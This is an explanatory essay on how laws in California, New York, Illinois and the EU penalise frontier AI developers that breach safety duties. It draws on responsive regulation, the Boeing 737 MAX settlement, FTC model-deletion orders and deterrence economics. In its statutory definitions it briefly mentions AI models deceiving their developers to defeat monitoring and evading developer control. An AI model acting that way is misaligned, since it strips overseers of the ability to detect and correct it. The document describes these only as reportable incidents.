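# Proportionate liability and penalties for AI developers that breach safety obligations

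## Safety obligations and what the law can do when one is broken

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) passed laws that require these companies to examine their models for severe risks, document how they manage those risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. A company that fails to do any of these is in breach, even if nobody is hurt. All four laws allow fines, and the EU law also allows orders to fix or withdraw a model. The laws mostly leave compensation for injuries to older law.

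As of December 2026, two of the four laws are in force. The EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main Illinois duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

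### What developers must do

The three state laws share most of their wording. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have the heaviest duties. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which contains its own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those levels, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of the company's internal use of its models.

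The risks in question are catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

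A developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can be critical even if nobody is injured. For example, the term covers a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

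New York's RAISE Act took its present form through the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. The 72 hours start no later than when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state office before they operate a frontier model in New York.

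The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, sets the same 72-hour limit and requires a similar filing. From 2028, it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

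European law covers a broader range of dangers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These providers must test their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

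### How a promise becomes a duty

Major AI developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before laws required them. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, but found that not all of the developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. No authority was responsible for enforcing the voluntary frameworks, though a developer that ignored its own risked criticism, and perhaps a complaint that it had misled its customers or investors.

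SB 53 requires the developers it covers to comply with their own safety frameworks, which makes the commitments they chose legally binding. Suppose a company's framework commits it to having outside experts test every new model before release, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. In 2024 this would have been only a broken promise, but under SB 53 it is a violation for which the state Attorney General can sue, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

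*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer and colleagues, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check developers' claims. But a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A penalty for breaking its own rules therefore gives a cautious developer some reason to promise less. The ten mandatory topics limit this, as does New York's requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail", and the Illinois audits may expose frameworks with little in them. Still, none of the three statutes sets a level of safety that a framework must reach.

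In the EU, the Act itself requires developers to assess and mitigate risk, so a developer can't weaken the duty by redrafting its own documents. It can, however, choose how to show that it complies. One option is to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to a framework of their own. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

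A signed code therefore has more legal weight than a voluntary promise but less than a statutory duty. Departing from it does not in itself infringe the Act. The Commission would still have to show that the company fell short of Article 55 or another provision, though it must take code commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company's promise can also become fully binding under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's published text. A provider in talks with the AI Office may offer specific measures against a systemic risk, which the Commission may then make binding by decision.

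### Breach and harm

Much of what follows a failure depends on whether it hurt anyone, and on whether there was a failure at all.

A developer can breach a safety obligation without causing anyone a loss, for example by reporting an incident three weeks late or skipping a promised test. There is then no one to compensate, so only a public authority can respond. All four laws allow it to, because none makes actual harm a condition of a fine. This matters because the duties concern events that lawmakers hope will never happen.

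*Breach that causes harm.* If a developer leaves out a safeguard that its framework requires, and an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the public authority can still act against the developer. The hospital may also have a claim for its losses under ordinary liability law, which the state statutes leave intact. The Illinois General Assembly, for example, provided that the new duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". To recover, the hospital must show that the breach caused the damage. If the developer's only breach was to report the attack late, it may not have done so.

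If a developer follows its framework fully and its model still causes harm, the regulator has no violation to penalise. This does not require unusual circumstances, because the state frameworks address only catastrophic risk. For example, an autonomous cyberattack that causes $300 million of damage but injures no one falls below the threshold. Whether the victims recover anything then depends on the general law of negligence and defective products. The legislatures of California and New York both wrote in their findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section of either statute imposes a general duty of care.

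### The available responses

The table sets out the main legal responses. Only some of them exist under the four AI laws.

| Response | Who brings it | What they must prove | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The injured person or business | A loss that the developer caused, and usually carelessness or a defective product | The claimant |
| Civil penalty | A state Attorney General; in the EU, the Commission | A breach; in the EU, also intent or negligence | The public purse |
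| Criminal sanction | A public prosecutor | A criminal offence, beyond reasonable doubt | The state, if the sentence is a fine |
| Corrective order | A regulator, or a court at a party's request | Non-compliance or, in the EU, a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Nobody; the developer bears the cost of the work |
| Withdrawal from the market | In the EU, the Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Nobody; the developer loses sales |

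The main sanction in the state laws is a civil penalty. The maximum is no more than a few million dollars per violation, compared with 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or more in the EU. In each state only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, so an injured citizen cannot sue for the breach itself. SB 53 does let safety staff sue a developer that retaliates against them for raising concerns. Illinois pays its penalties into a fund that the Attorney General's office uses for compliance projects, so the victims of a breach have no claim on the money.

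State and European authorities must prove different things. In the state cases, the Attorney General does not have to show that the developer broke the rule intentionally or carelessly, although a developer accused of making a false statement has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". It must also give the company a hearing, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

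The state penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, although every frontier developer must report incidents. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hides a critical incident breaks the law in all three states, but none of the three Acts provides a civil penalty for it.

None of the four laws attaches a criminal sanction to the duties described here. A prosecutor would need some other offence, such as fraud.

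The EU goes furthest beyond the states in its powers to order corrections and withdrawals. The Commission may request that a provider bring itself into compliance, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores the request faces a fine. The Commission can request risk reduction without a breach if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, on a prima facie finding (one that holds at first sight) of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". The state Acts give officials no comparable power to order a safety fix or a recall, though a court may be able to grant an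 injunction under general law.

### Four aims and two senses of "proportionate"

Lawmakers and courts use these responses for four different purposes.

- **Compensation** makes good the injured party's loss, as far as money can.
- **Deterrence** makes a breach costly enough that developers choose to comply beforehand.
- **Punishment** imposes a burden because the conduct deserves it, whether or not the burden changes anyone's later behaviour.
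- **Repair** mends the harm or corrects its cause. The means are restorative remedies, such as compensation, disclosure of what went wrong or a supervised change of practice.

A single response rarely serves all four aims. A civil penalty can deter and punish, but it pays the victim nothing. Damages compensate the victim, but they deter only to the extent that developers expect injured people to sue and win. A corrective order can remove the cause of a breach but leave the developer with whatever it gained from it. *SB 53*, a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, calls the Californian statute "preventive, not punitive". That describes its duties fairly, since they apply before any harm occurs, but it is less clear that the penalty for breaching them is large enough to prevent much.

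People on every side of these debates ask for "proportionate" remedies, but the word has two meanings. The first is that the size of a penalty fits the breach. Article 101 uses the word this way when it requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and to reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The state laws likewise tie the amount to the severity of the violation. This meaning has little bearing on compensatory damages, which depend on the size of the loss, because even a small lapse can cause an enormous loss.

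The second meaning concerns how several wrongdoers divide the damages. Suppose a court puts a loss at $10 million and holds the developer 30 per cent responsible, with the rest falling on the business that deployed the model and the person who misused it. Under proportionate liability, the developer pays only $3 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $10 million from the developer, who must then try to recover the others' shares. New York's RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to assert that someone else was responsible for the harm, but does not specify which of the two rules applies.

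The two meanings of "proportionate" can justify a severe penalty but only a small share of liability in the same case. A developer that falsified its safety tests has committed a grave breach and may deserve a penalty near the maximum, even if it is liable for only a small share of the victims' losses because a criminal deliberately misused the model.

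## How repair and punishment lead to different remedies

In the case of the hospital whose computers an attacker shut down, a court that wants to repair the damage has to find out what the hospital lost, and a regulator with the same aim will want to know why the developer left out the safeguard. An authority that wants to punish looks for blame by asking whether managers knew about the omission, hid it, or had done it before. The two inquiries can therefore lead to very different sums.

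The choice of aim also affects who gets the money and on what conditions.

| | Repair | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Role of fault | May decide whether the developer pays, but rarely how much | Raises or lowers the amount |
| Who receives the money | The injured party, or a project that corrects the cause | Usually the state; punitive damages, which go to a claimant, are an exception |
| Insurance | Can normally pay | Often barred, by law or by the terms of a settlement |
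| Admission | Valuable, because it explains the failure | Unnecessary if the authority can prove the breach |
| Nobody was hurt | No compensation, but the cause still needs correcting | A full penalty remains possible |

The hospital receives the same compensation whether the developer or its insurer pays. But if an insurer pays a fine, the developer loses only the resulting increase in its premiums, so the fine barely punishes it.

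Admissions are harder to arrange. Repair depends on the developer explaining what went wrong, but claimants and prosecutors can use that explanation against it, so its lawyers will usually advise it to say little.

### Persuasion first, then escalation

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite has made the best-known case for starting with repair. In restorative justice, the people affected by a wrong meet those responsible and work out how to put it right. Braithwaite (2002), in *Restorative and Responsive Justice for the Whole of Law*, starts from the premise that injustice harms people, so justice should heal them. He would focus proceedings on the problem instead of the accused, who is the focus of a criminal trial. If a developer skipped a safety test, its engineers and managers would meet the regulator and people exposed to the risk to establish why, before anyone settled on a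 penalty.

Braithwaite would keep punishment alongside repair, and *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which he wrote with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, sets out when a regulator should use each. Their argument draws on Braithwaite's fieldwork with inspectors and executives in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Many nursing home managers agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, often simply because the law required the improvements. Threatening such people can insult them and weaken their goodwill. Other managers would cheat whenever they gained from it. A regulator often can't tell which kind of manager it is dealing with, and the same manager may behave both ways at different times.

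Punishment also takes up regulators' time. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that a mining inspectorate that punishes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishing first also encourages firms to hunt for loopholes, which the state then closes with ever more detailed rules. Frontier AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators of such industries have to rely heavily on persuasion.

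Their solution is tit-for-tat, a strategy that the political scientist John Scholz had taken from game theory and applied to regulation. The regulator starts by cooperating, punishes the firm promptly if it cheats, and forgives it and cooperates again once it returns to compliance. A firm that cares only about profit learns that steady compliance costs less than repeated punishment, while a conscientious firm never has to be threatened.

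The *enforcement pyramid* puts this into practice as a series of increasingly severe responses. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators use it most. Warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties come next, and the suspension or loss of a licence to operate is at the narrow top. The top matters even if a regulator rarely uses it, because firms take persuasion more seriously when they know what could follow. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who helped run US price controls during the Second World War and judged that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey if the threat to the evaders was credible. Those figures are one administrator's impression, but they show why a mostly cooperative system still needs severe sanctions.

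The EU AI Act comes fairly close to this design, since the AI Office can move from dialogue to formal requests, fines and withdrawal of a model. The state laws have little above the base except their civil penalty. They resemble another proposal in the same book, enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own safety rules and the government approves them, then enforces them if the firm doesn't. SB 53 requires firms to write their own rules and lets the government enforce them, but it doesn't require the government to approve them, which is one reason a vague framework is a problem.

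A well-funded developer could exploit a lenient regulator by negotiating politely, promising reforms, and returning to its old habits when the regulator's attention moves elsewhere. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that profit-driven firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades, so they argue that the regulator must escalate as soon as a firm cheats. This works only if the regulator discovers the cheating, deals with the firm again, and has a sanction that hurts.

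A frontier developer will deal with its regulators for years, which favours starting with persuasion. But a skipped internal test may leave no trace outside the company, and a large developer can easily afford the state penalties. A developer's first serious breach could also be a catastrophe, which is rarely true of a nursing home's, and a regulator cannot make up for early leniency if the damage is irreversible. The case for starting with persuasion is therefore much stronger for a late report than for, say, the theft of a model that can help design weapons.

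Responsive regulation has a mixed record in practice. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* lists supporting evidence, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), which concluded that a mixture of interventions was likely to work best. But *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) observes that regulators have found gradual escalation difficult to carry out, and suggests that the idea appeals to them partly because it endorses their professional autonomy.

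**Can diffuse victims take part?** A restorative meeting needs people who can attend it. If a developer's breach slightly raises everyone's risk of a pandemic, it affects billions of people, and most will never hear about it. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is *tripartism*, which makes a public-interest group a third party alongside the regulator and the firm. The group would have the same information and power to sue as the regulator, and would sit in on negotiations. Braithwaite considers a third party essential because he expects money to capture and corrupt the regulator without one.

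This reply works better for oversight than for healing, because a well-informed group can notice that a settlement is too lenient but can't accept an apology on behalf of billions of people. New York and Illinois have also ruled out private lawsuits over a breach, so a group there couldn't use the threat of a lawsuit to make a regulator listen.

### Boeing's 737 MAX settlement

Boeing and the US Department of Justice combined repair and punishment in a single agreement after two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, and their later dealings tested whether prosecutors would escalate. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigations of both crashes examined MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control system.

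Prosecutors charged Boeing with deception, not with causing the deaths. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft. In January 2021 the company signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, under which prosecutors filed a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States but suspended the case for three years while Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2,513.6 million, in three parts.

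| Part | Amount | Share of total | Basis | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10% | What Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training | US Treasury |
| Airline compensation | $1,770 million | 70% | Airlines' direct losses while the plane was grounded | Boeing's airline customers |
| Families' fund | $500 million | 20% | A lump sum, with no stated formula | Heirs and relatives of those killed |

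The parties calculated the penalty under the federal sentencing guidelines, which take a base amount, here Boeing's gain, and multiply it according to a "culpability score". Boeing's size raised its score, as did the fact that someone with substantial authority took part in the offence, condoned it or ignored it, while its cooperation and acceptance of responsibility lowered it. The resulting multiplier of between 1 and 2 gave a range of $243.6 million to $487.2 million. Prosecutors chose the bottom of that range, so the penalty only equalled what Boeing had saved.

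The headline total also overstated the new cost, because the airline figure included payments that Boeing had already made. Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski reported in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* that Boeing took a $743.6 million charge against its earnings for the deal. That equals the penalty plus the families' fund, which suggests that Boeing had accounted for the airline money earlier.

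The agreement treated the penalty differently from the compensation. Boeing could not claim a tax deduction for the penalty or accept reimbursement for it, but these bans did not cover the other payments. Families could take money from the fund and still sue. Boeing's admission also helped relatives who had come forward. In October 2022 the court held that they were legally victims of the conspiracy Boeing had admitted, which gave them a right to consult the prosecutors.

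#### The breach and the failed plea

The part of the settlement meant to correct the cause was less successful. Boeing promised a compliance programme to prevent fraud against its regulators and reported on it to the department at least every three months. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because they believed that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

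In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement, for reasons given in an attachment to the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing had itself warned, in assessments between 2021 and 2023, that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver an unairworthy plane. According to the department, senior executives prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over reducing out-of-order work, and the compliance staff responsible for preventing fraud had no part in the assessments. The victims' lawyers told the court that the department acted only because a panel had come off an Alaska Airlines plane. If they were right, the department learned less from three years of Boeing's reports than from that accident.

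Prosecutors then escalated, and in July 2024 they and Boeing proposed a guilty plea with probation and an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the plea in his *Order* (2024). He objected that it required the government to choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity and inclusion, which he believed would bring race into the choice. He also objected that the plea sidelined the court, because the monitor would report to the government, Boeing could strike out one of six candidates, and the judge could not require Boeing to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as a condition of probation.

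The agreement that followed in May 2025 asked for more money and less supervision. The department dropped the demand for a guilty plea. Boeing agreed to:

- raise the total criminal penalty to $487.2 million, of which it had already paid half;
- pay another $444.5 million to the families, divided equally among the estates of those killed;
- spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety;
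- hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing in place of a monitor;
- hold a meeting between its board and any families who wished to attend.

The board meeting is the most recognisably restorative term, and at least 80 per cent of the directors had to attend in person.

Judge O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the charge in November 2025 without endorsing the deal. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) found that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep the flying public safe. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had already confessed. But under the case law, a judge cannot refuse a dismissal merely because the prosecutor has made a poor choice. An appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused to rehear them in May, according to the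 U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

Compensation was the most successful part, though it was slow. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that payments from the second fund were about to start, more than seven years after the crashes. The two funds together average about $2.7 million for each person killed. By comparison, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to one victim's family in August 2026, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). The equal shares spared families from proving their individual losses, but they were no substitute for a damages claim.

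The Boeing case supports the worry about rich firms, but the 2021 agreement left Boeing largely to supervise its own repair, so the agreement's failure is weak evidence about repair under close supervision. The government's retreat after 2024 is more troubling for the pyramid. The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case* notes that a guilty plea could have threatened Boeing's contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, although the agencies could have waived any restrictions. A government may hesitate to use its harshest sanction on a company it depends on, and some governments already depend on frontier developers.

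The families' experience also qualifies the case for participation. These victims were identifiable, organised and represented by lawyers, and they had a right to be heard, but they could not block the outcome. The U.S. Department of Justice told the court that about 90 relatives and lawyers joined one consultation in December 2024, and those present wanted a trial.

### Which corrective orders suit an AI safety breach

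Boeing's case was about how the company was run. With AI, a regulator can also act on the product itself. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models they built with unlawfully used data. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, after disgorgement orders, which make a wrongdoer give up its profits.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had misled users about facial recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent, and to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose shop surveillance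 system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, was ordered to delete the images and any models it had made from them, and to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

Deleting the model made sense in these cases because it was built with the unlawful data. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept what it gained from misusing them. The remedy also required no estimate of that gain in dollars, which suited a case where the FTC collected no fine.

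Deleting the model usually does not repair a breached safety duty. If a developer skips a test, the model may still be safe, and deleting it would destroy an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars and disrupt its users without correcting the omission. Deletion could also hinder repair, because investigators need the model to find out what went wrong. If the developer had already released the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, deletion would come too late. Deletion fits best where the training itself was the breach, for example if a developer had promised to stop at a certain level of capability and carried on, or where nobody can make the model acceptably safe. Even then, a regulator might do better to order that the model be stored securely and not deployed until the investigation ends.

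*Retraining* suits a defect in the model, such as a tendency to help with attacks that its safeguards should have blocked. It is hard to verify that retraining has worked, because the model may pass the tests that prompted the order and fail others. Outside testers should therefore check the model with tests the developer hasn't seen.

An outside monitor is the natural remedy for a broken process, especially where a company has repeatedly ignored its framework or misled a regulator. Boeing's history shows why someone other than the company should choose the monitor and why the reports should go straight to the regulator or court. It also shows why the company should have to follow the recommendations or justify its refusal to someone who can overrule it. Monitoring a frontier developer would also require people who understand its systems, and many of them work for its competitors or hope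 to work for the developer.

*Funded safety research* suits a breach that has raised a risk for everyone and left no victim to pay. But a frontier developer already spends heavily on safety and could relabel part of that spending as the remedy. Boeing's $455 million has a similar weakness, because the agreement counts spending from July 2024, ten months before the parties signed it. Existing spending would be harder to pass off as a payment to an independent research body. Such a payment would still not correct the developer's own fault, so a corrective order should accompany it.

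### Protecting the reports that repair depends on

All these remedies require someone to learn what happened, and fear of punishment gives people a reason to keep quiet. US aviation faced this problem in 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. They had told their company, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

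The FAA responded with a national reporting programme. Because the FAA could also suspend pilots' licences, in 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes identifying details from each report, looks for hazards and issues warnings. The FAA may not use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

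Reporting can also spare a pilot from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported the event within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver removes only the punishment, and the FAA can still record that the violation occurred.

Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA finds it, stops it at once and carries out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. Waiving the penalty in exchange for repair goes further than the reduced fines that some regulators offer for self-reporting. Neither programme would have protected Boeing, because its pilots deliberately deceived the FAA.

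AI developers have less protection when they report incidents. SB 53 exempts their incident reports from California's public records law, but it doesn't prevent the Attorney General from using a report as evidence that the developer broke its own framework. A developer that is unsure whether an event counts as critical therefore has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't bring penalty cases and so could serve as a counterpart to NASA. To make that separation useful, the legislature would have to limit what the office can tell the Attorney General about honest mistakes, and keep the full penalty for developers that conceal an incident.

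## How large a penalty must be to deter a breach

A penalty deters a breach only if the developer expects to lose more from the breach than it gains. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue promises in its safety framework that outside experts will evaluate every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. To get ahead of a competitor, it releases a model 90 days before the evaluation is done. The early release earns an extra $40 million in profit, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a regulator will discover the breach and obtain a fine. The model causes no harm, so nobody can claim damages.

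### Gain, detection and the smallest fine that works

The economics of penalties largely goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make if they expect to gain more from it than from their other options, and set aside theories about criminal character. If an offence brings in an income *Y*, and the offender pays a fine *f* with probability *p*, the offender keeps *Y* − *pf* on average.

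A breach is therefore profitable whenever the gain exceeds *p* × *f*. At a 20 per cent chance, a fine of $100 million costs the hypothetical developer only $20 million on average, half of its $40 million gain. To deter the breach, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the probability, which is $40 million ÷ 0.2 = $200 million.

This calculation does not use annual revenue. A fine of $200 million is 1 per cent of the developer's revenue, but deterring a company a tenth of the size would take the same fine if its gain and chance of paying were the same. Revenue matters indirectly, because large companies tend to gain more from an early launch and can afford larger fines. The state penalties of a few million dollars would be too small even if detection were certain, because the fine would still have to exceed $40 million.

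The break-even figure assumes that the developer sees no difference between losing $40 million for certain and a one-in-five chance of losing $200 million. Becker showed that raising the fine deters offenders who dislike risk more than raising the probability of a penalty by the same percentage, while the reverse is true for offenders who like risk. A developer that is short of money and needs a successful launch to survive may act more like an offender who likes risk, in which case better detection would deter it more than a bigger fine.

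### Penalties based on harm

A fine slightly above $200 million would deter the hypothetical developer but not a rival that could gain $90 million from the same omission. Regulators rarely know how much each company stands to gain. The standard rule bases the fine on the harm caused, not on the company's gain. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces this rule to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

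If a breach does harm *H*, and the offender pays with probability *p*, the total payment should be *H*/*p*. The offender then pays *p* × *H*/*p* = *H* on average, so a company will commit the breach only if it gains more than the harm it causes. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this the "multiplier principle" and gives the example of a violation with a 25 per cent chance of punishment, for which the penalty should be four times the harm.

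The hypothetical developer hurt nobody, so *H* has to be the expected harm from such a breach. Suppose releasing an untested model adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, and the fine should be $500 million. A fine of that size deters the developer and its rival without anyone having to know what either would gain.

The developer's total payments, including damages and fines, should equal *H*/*p*, the harm divided by the probability that the developer is held liable. Suppose a breach causes $100 million in losses and that probability is one in five, so the total should be $500 million. If the victims recover all their losses in court, the fine should be $400 million. If the court and the regulator each multiplied the harm by five, the developer would pay $1 billion, twice the correct amount. Polinsky and Shavell would also add the public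 cost of imposing the fine, because the offender causes that too.

Polinsky and Shavell (1994) argue in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that harm-based penalties deter more reliably than gain-based ones when the regulator makes mistakes. Suppose the regulator bases the fine on the invented developer's gain, but underestimates that gain by 10 per cent, at $36 million, and sets the fine at $180 million. The developer expects to pay $36 million, so it goes ahead, and society bears $100 million of expected harm for a $40 million gain. If the regulator instead bases the fine on harm and underestimates the harm by 10 per cent, the fine falls to $450 million. The developer then expects to pay $90 million, which is more than its gain, so it still complies.

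That argument depends on estimates of harm being roughly right. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much one missed evaluation raises the risk of a catastrophe, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. A regulator can reconstruct the developer's gain from launch plans and sales records, though it may miss benefits such as cheaper fundraising. For a clear duty, such as a promised evaluation, it is probably better to set the fine well above the gain divided by the probability of a penalty. Developers should always perform such a duty, so the fine doesn't need to allow for profitable exceptions. Harm is the better basis where losses have occurred or experts can estimate them, and where the conduct has benefits worth preserving.

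The same reasoning shows a weakness in Boeing's 2021 criminal penalty, which equalled what the company had saved. Taken alone, a penalty of that size would make a company indifferent between complying and breaching only if it were certain to be caught.

### How detection changes the fine

When the detection rate is low, small changes in it have large effects on the penalty needed to deter a breach. In the table, the developer's gain stays at $40 million and the expected harm at $100 million.

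| Chance of paying | Fine needed to cancel the gain | Share of annual revenue | Fine based on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 million | 0.2% | $100 million |
| 50% | $80 million | 0.4% | $200 million |
| 20% | $200 million | 1% | $500 million |
| 10% | $400 million | 2% | $1 billion |
| 5% | $800 million | 4% | $2 billion |
| 1% | $4 billion | 20% | $10 billion |

A regulator would struggle to tell whether its chance of discovering a breach is 5 per cent or 1 per cent, because it can't count the breaches it never discovers. Yet the fine needed to deter a breach is five times as large at 1 per cent as at 5 per cent. The developer doesn't know the true chance either, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that its behaviour depends on what it believes the chance to be.

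Raising the detection rate is often easier than raising the fine. If the Illinois audits raised the chance of detection from 20 to 50 per cent, the necessary fine would fall from $200 million to $80 million. Protecting whistleblowers also makes detection more likely.

Becker's model seems to recommend catching fewer offenders and fining them more, because inspectors and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. In the extreme case, a government would catch almost nobody and impose the largest possible fine. Later work found several reasons to stop well short of that. Offenders may dislike risk or lack the money, the public may think a huge fine unfair, and lesser offences need lesser fines. Inspecting AI developers also allows a regulator to discover a missing evaluation and have someone carry it out before the model does any damage, which a large fine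 after the event can't do.

Investigators' mistakes also raise the necessary fine. Suppose the 20 per cent is only the chance of an investigation, and that investigators wrongly clear 10 per cent of guilty developers and wrongly penalise 10 per cent of innocent ones. A developer that breaches then has an 18 per cent chance of being fined, and one that complies has a 2 per cent chance. Breaching adds 16 percentage points to the risk of a fine, so the fine must exceed $40 million ÷ 0.16, or $250 million. Vague frameworks make both kinds of mistake more likely.

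Delay weakens a fine further. If a developer can earn 10 per cent a year on its money and expects to pay five years after the breach, a $200 million fine is worth only about $124 million to it when it decides whether to breach. The fine would have to be about $322 million to deter as much as a $200 million fine paid immediately.

### Why penalise a breach that hurt nobody

A legislature could make developers pay only if they cause harm, instead of fining them for the breach itself. In principle this deters equally well, provided the developer can pay for the harm. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue faces either a $500 million fine for the breach, with a one-in-five chance of paying, or a certain bill for $100 billion if the catastrophe happens. It could probably pay the $500 million but not the $100 billion.

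*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability works well if companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it is cheap to run because it applies only after an accident. Regulation works better if a company could not pay for all the harm it caused, or if victims might never sue.

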